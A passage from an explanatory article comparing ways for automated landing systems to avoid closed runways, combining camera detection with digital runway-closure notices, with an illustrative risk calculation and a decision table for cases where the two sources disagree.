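With this design, a dispatcher puzzled by a notice can phone the airport, which software cannot easily do. The rule covers moved thresholds as well as closures, and it produces no alarms on final approach. The design works best if the dispatcher's decision goes straight into the aircraft's software. At Melbourne, both dispatchers had used the correct runway length, but each crew could still select the full runway from a menu. If the dispatchers' entries had removed that option, neither crew could have used the wrong length in its take-off calculation.

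Its weakness is that it misses changes that come after the dispatcher has finished. In the earlier example, the 75 or so aircraft already in the air would all depend on somebody telling their crews about the change.

### Training the camera to recognise closures

Engineers could train the runway detector, or a separate network, to find crosses, barricades and vehicles. A camera records the pavement as it is at the time of landing, even if the notices are wrong. It could detect a disabled aircraft that has been on the runway for only five minutes, and it keeps working if every data link fails, or if the notice system and the controller both fail, as at Denver in 2001.

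A camera can miss a closure because many closures have no marking and a flat cross is hard to make out until late in the approach. Designers can account for this by having the network output either "closure found" or "nothing found". It would have no "open" output, because an image cannot establish that a runway is open.

### Blocking runways that a notice closes

Here the software reads the notices itself and withholds guidance to a closed runway. To do this well, it has to

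1. download the notices for the destination and alternates before departure, and keep updating them in flight;
2. use the aircraft's position to identify the runway it is lined up with, instead of trusting the flight plan;
3. work out that runway's state at the expected landing time, with a margin either side;
4. show the crew the notice behind any refusal.

The margin is meant for cases like the Bamboo Airways flight, which was scheduled to depart five minutes before the runway restriction began. If the software blocks a runway 15 minutes before it closes, an aircraft running slightly late will not reach the runway as crews move in.

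Fatigue and flight delays do not cause such software to skip the final review, and it can act hours before a camera could detect anything. Newer versions of Garmin Autoland suggest the approach is practical, at least for closures of whole airports. The approach still fails if the operator publishes the notice late, words it badly or forgets to publish it.

### Requiring both to agree

The last design allows a landing only if the notices show the runway as open and the camera finds no closure. If the software instead reported a closure only when both sources showed one, it would miss every closure that either source missed. With the error rates used below, that would be 31 per cent of closures, more than either source misses alone.

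If the system rejects a runway whenever either the camera or the notices indicate a closure, it will accept a closed runway only if both sources miss it. However, a false alarm from either source can stop a landing.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers here are invented to show how the designs compare. Suppose 1 approach in 100,000 is to a closed runway of which the flight plan is unaware, so people have already missed it. The notice software misses 2 per cent of these closures and the camera misses 30 per cent. If the misses are independent, the share of all approaches that still reach a closed runway is

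1/100,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 6 in 100 million

But some closures are sudden. If 1 per cent of them happen too late for a notice and leave nothing the camera can recognise, the share becomes

1/100,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.30) ≈ 16 in 100 million

| Protection | Undetected closures per 100 million approaches, misses independent | The same, if 1% of closures escape both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
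| Camera only | 300 | 307 |
| Notices only | 20 | 30 |
| Both | 6 | 16 |

Most of the benefit comes from the notices. Adding the camera roughly halves the number of closures still missed, and most of the rest are sudden closures. Cutting the camera's miss rate from 30 to 10 per cent would lower the final figure from 16 to 12. Halving the share of sudden closures that both the notices and the camera miss would lower it to 11, so faster reporting from the airport could help more than a much better network.

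The assumption that the camera and the notices fail independently is also doubtful, because the same airport staff issue the notice and lay out the cross, and a hurried closure may get neither. If the camera missed 80 per cent of the closures that the notices missed, the result would again be 16 in 100 million, even without any sudden closures.

False alarms are harder to tolerate. Suppose the camera wrongly reports a closure on 1 approach in 1,000. In 100 million approaches, it would give about 100,000 false alarms and, if it works alone, 700 correct ones, so only 0.7 per cent of its alarms would be correct. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would get one false alarm every day and one correct alarm about every five months.

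Once software has blocked the runways that the notices close, only 14 of the camera's correct alarms per 100 million approaches would be for closures the notices had missed. The camera would still raise the same 100,000 false alarms. The same airline would wait nearly 20 years for one correct alarm of this kind.

### When the notices and the camera disagree

Comparing all four combinations requires one more invented number. Suppose the notices wrongly show an open runway as closed on 1 approach in 10,000, perhaps because works finished early. The table gives the resulting chance that the runway is closed, leaving out the sudden closures. It also gives a sensible action at 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the threshold, the two ends of the range over which Daedalean's system works. On the usual path, an airliner at 140 knots is about 210 metres up and 51 seconds from the threshold at 2 nautical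 miles. At 0.3 nautical miles it is 45 metres up and has less than 8 seconds left.

| Notices | Camera | Chance the runway is closed | Action at 2 nautical miles | Action at 0.3 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing found | 6 in 100 million | Continue and keep checking | Land |
| Open | Closure found | 1 in 7,000 | Continue, alert the crew, ask the tower and refresh the notices; go around if the alarm is still unresolved at a set height | Go around |
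| Closed | Nothing found | 1 in 35 | Withhold guidance; change runway or go around unless the tower confirms that this one has reopened | Go around, unless the tower has already confirmed the reopening |
| Closed | Closure found | 99% | Withhold guidance; change runway or go around | Go around |

The two kinds of disagreement should be handled differently. When the notices list a closure but the camera finds no sign of one, the runway is closed about once in 35 cases, a risk no airline would accept for a landing. Not seeing a closure marking is especially weak evidence that the runway is open at 2 nautical miles, where a flat cross is too small to make out.

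A camera alarm on a runway that the notices show as open is nearly always false. At 2 nautical miles the crew have time to look and ask, so an immediate go-around would be unnecessary. At 0.3 nautical miles they do not have time, and with these numbers, going around makes sense if landing on a closed runway would be more than about 7,000 times as harmful as a needless go-around. The crash at Mexico City killed 73 people, so the ratio may well be higher for an airliner. But some closed runways are empty and undamaged, and a go-around from 45 metres carries some risk.

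### Needless go-arounds

A crew that went around at every camera alarm would soon switch the camera off. The most direct remedy is to lower the false alarm rate. At one false alarm per 100,000 approaches, the camera would give about 70 false alarms for each useful one, instead of 7,000.

An engineer would need about 300,000 independent approaches without a false alarm to show, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that a network's false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000 approaches. Public datasets contain far fewer, but an airline could collect that many in a year by running the detector on ordinary flights without connecting its output to any other system.

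Requiring an alarm to last for several frames removes random errors but not systematic ones. Crossing tar lines or a badly scrubbed marking might trigger the detector on every approach to the same runway. But such errors are easy to find, and an airline could list the runways where they occur for people to review.

Notices cause fewer false alarms in this example, and the crew learn of them much earlier. If the software blocks a runway an hour before landing, the crew can plan for another one or call the airport, whereas a block at 45 metres forces a go-around.

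### Stale notices and lost data links

A notice can be missing when a closure begins or still in force after it ends. In the second case, which could have happened at Baltimore, the software can refuse guidance until it receives a cancellation, because a crew who can still land without the camera lose little.

A notice that arrives late is more dangerous, and controllers can miss it too. In the account published by AVweb, a controller learned by word of mouth that an airport would close overnight for four nights. The facility checked notices as part of its daily checklists, but the airport had issued this one after the latest check. It appeared only when a supervisor refreshed the feed. Software can refresh its notices every few minutes, which makes that gap much shorter.

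The software needs a third runway status, besides open and closed, for when the data link is lost. If the aircraft has received nothing for an hour, the software has to be able to tell whether there was no news or no connection. A server could send a short message every few minutes with the number of the latest notice. Because countries number their notices in series, software that holds numbers 14 and 16 could also work out that it lacks number 15, or at least that it should check.

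When the connection fails, the notices stored before departure remain useful because they include nearly all planned closures. Software should therefore add updates to them and never replace them with the latest FIS-B broadcast, which may omit a long closure still in force. The display can show when the last update arrived, and the crew can ask the tower about any later changes.

### Moved thresholds

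A runway with a moved threshold is neither fully open nor closed, so software that refuses to estimate the aircraft's pose from it discards useful information. If a digital notice gives the new threshold position, the software can calculate the pose twice, once with the surveyed corners and once with the changed ones, and compare how well each set fits the image.

A monitor that has only the old runway corners can't distinguish a correct reading of a changed runway from a network error. The notice lets it test the changed corners too. If the changed corners fit and the old ones do not, the camera and the notice confirm each other, and the aircraft can follow the new path. If the old corners fit better, either the network has marked the old threshold or the notice is wrong. The software can't determine which, so it should withhold guidance and let the crew land visually or go elsewhere.

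The same comparison would have shown the two crews at Darwin in 2021 that the threshold of runway 11 had not moved.

### The tower and the pilot

A control tower may reduce the need to combine the camera with notices. The FAA's *Airport Conditions*, a section of its orders for controllers, requires a controller to tell a pilot who asks to land on a closed runway that it is closed. If the pilot persists, the controller quotes the notice and refuses clearance. Controllers must also pass on news of construction in time for pilots to use it. If they learn of an unsafe condition and cannot reach the airport's management, they issue the notice themselves.

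A tower is probably the best protection against sudden closures, because controllers can often see the runway and speak to every crew at once. But controllers make mistakes, as the clearance at Denver showed, and a pilot who insists may still land at their own risk if this would not disrupt other traffic. Many small airports have no tower, or one that closes at night, when much runway work takes place.

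Speech is also a barrier for software. In *Emergency Autoland*, an article published by EASA, Franklin (2021) notes that the system can announce its intentions but cannot act on controllers' spoken instructions. Until towers send clearances as data, a pilot would have to enter the change.

A pilot on board can interpret an unclear notice, recognise a line of barricades, and land without the camera if the software wrongly blocks a runway. Pilots should therefore be able to override the block, at least after the tower confirms that the runway is open. The software should show them the notice and its age so that they can check it before overriding.

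The King Air flight shows that capable pilots may still leave the decision to the system. According to the aircraft's operator, they did so partly because the emergency system is all-or-nothing. That was a reasonable choice with so much else to deal with. If the system had picked a closed runway, they would have had to notice while wearing oxygen masks in icing cloud. Pilots can help most when the warning comes early, and at 0.3 nautical miles most crews can do little more than follow the instruction on the screen.

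An aircraft with no pilot on board needs a way to resolve the "closed" and "unknown" cases before it begins the approach. A remote operator could call the tower or the airport, and the aircraft could carry enough fuel to hold in the meantime. If no reply comes, it has to go to another airport, so its flight plan needs an alternate that does not rely on the same notice feed and is not affected by the same construction.
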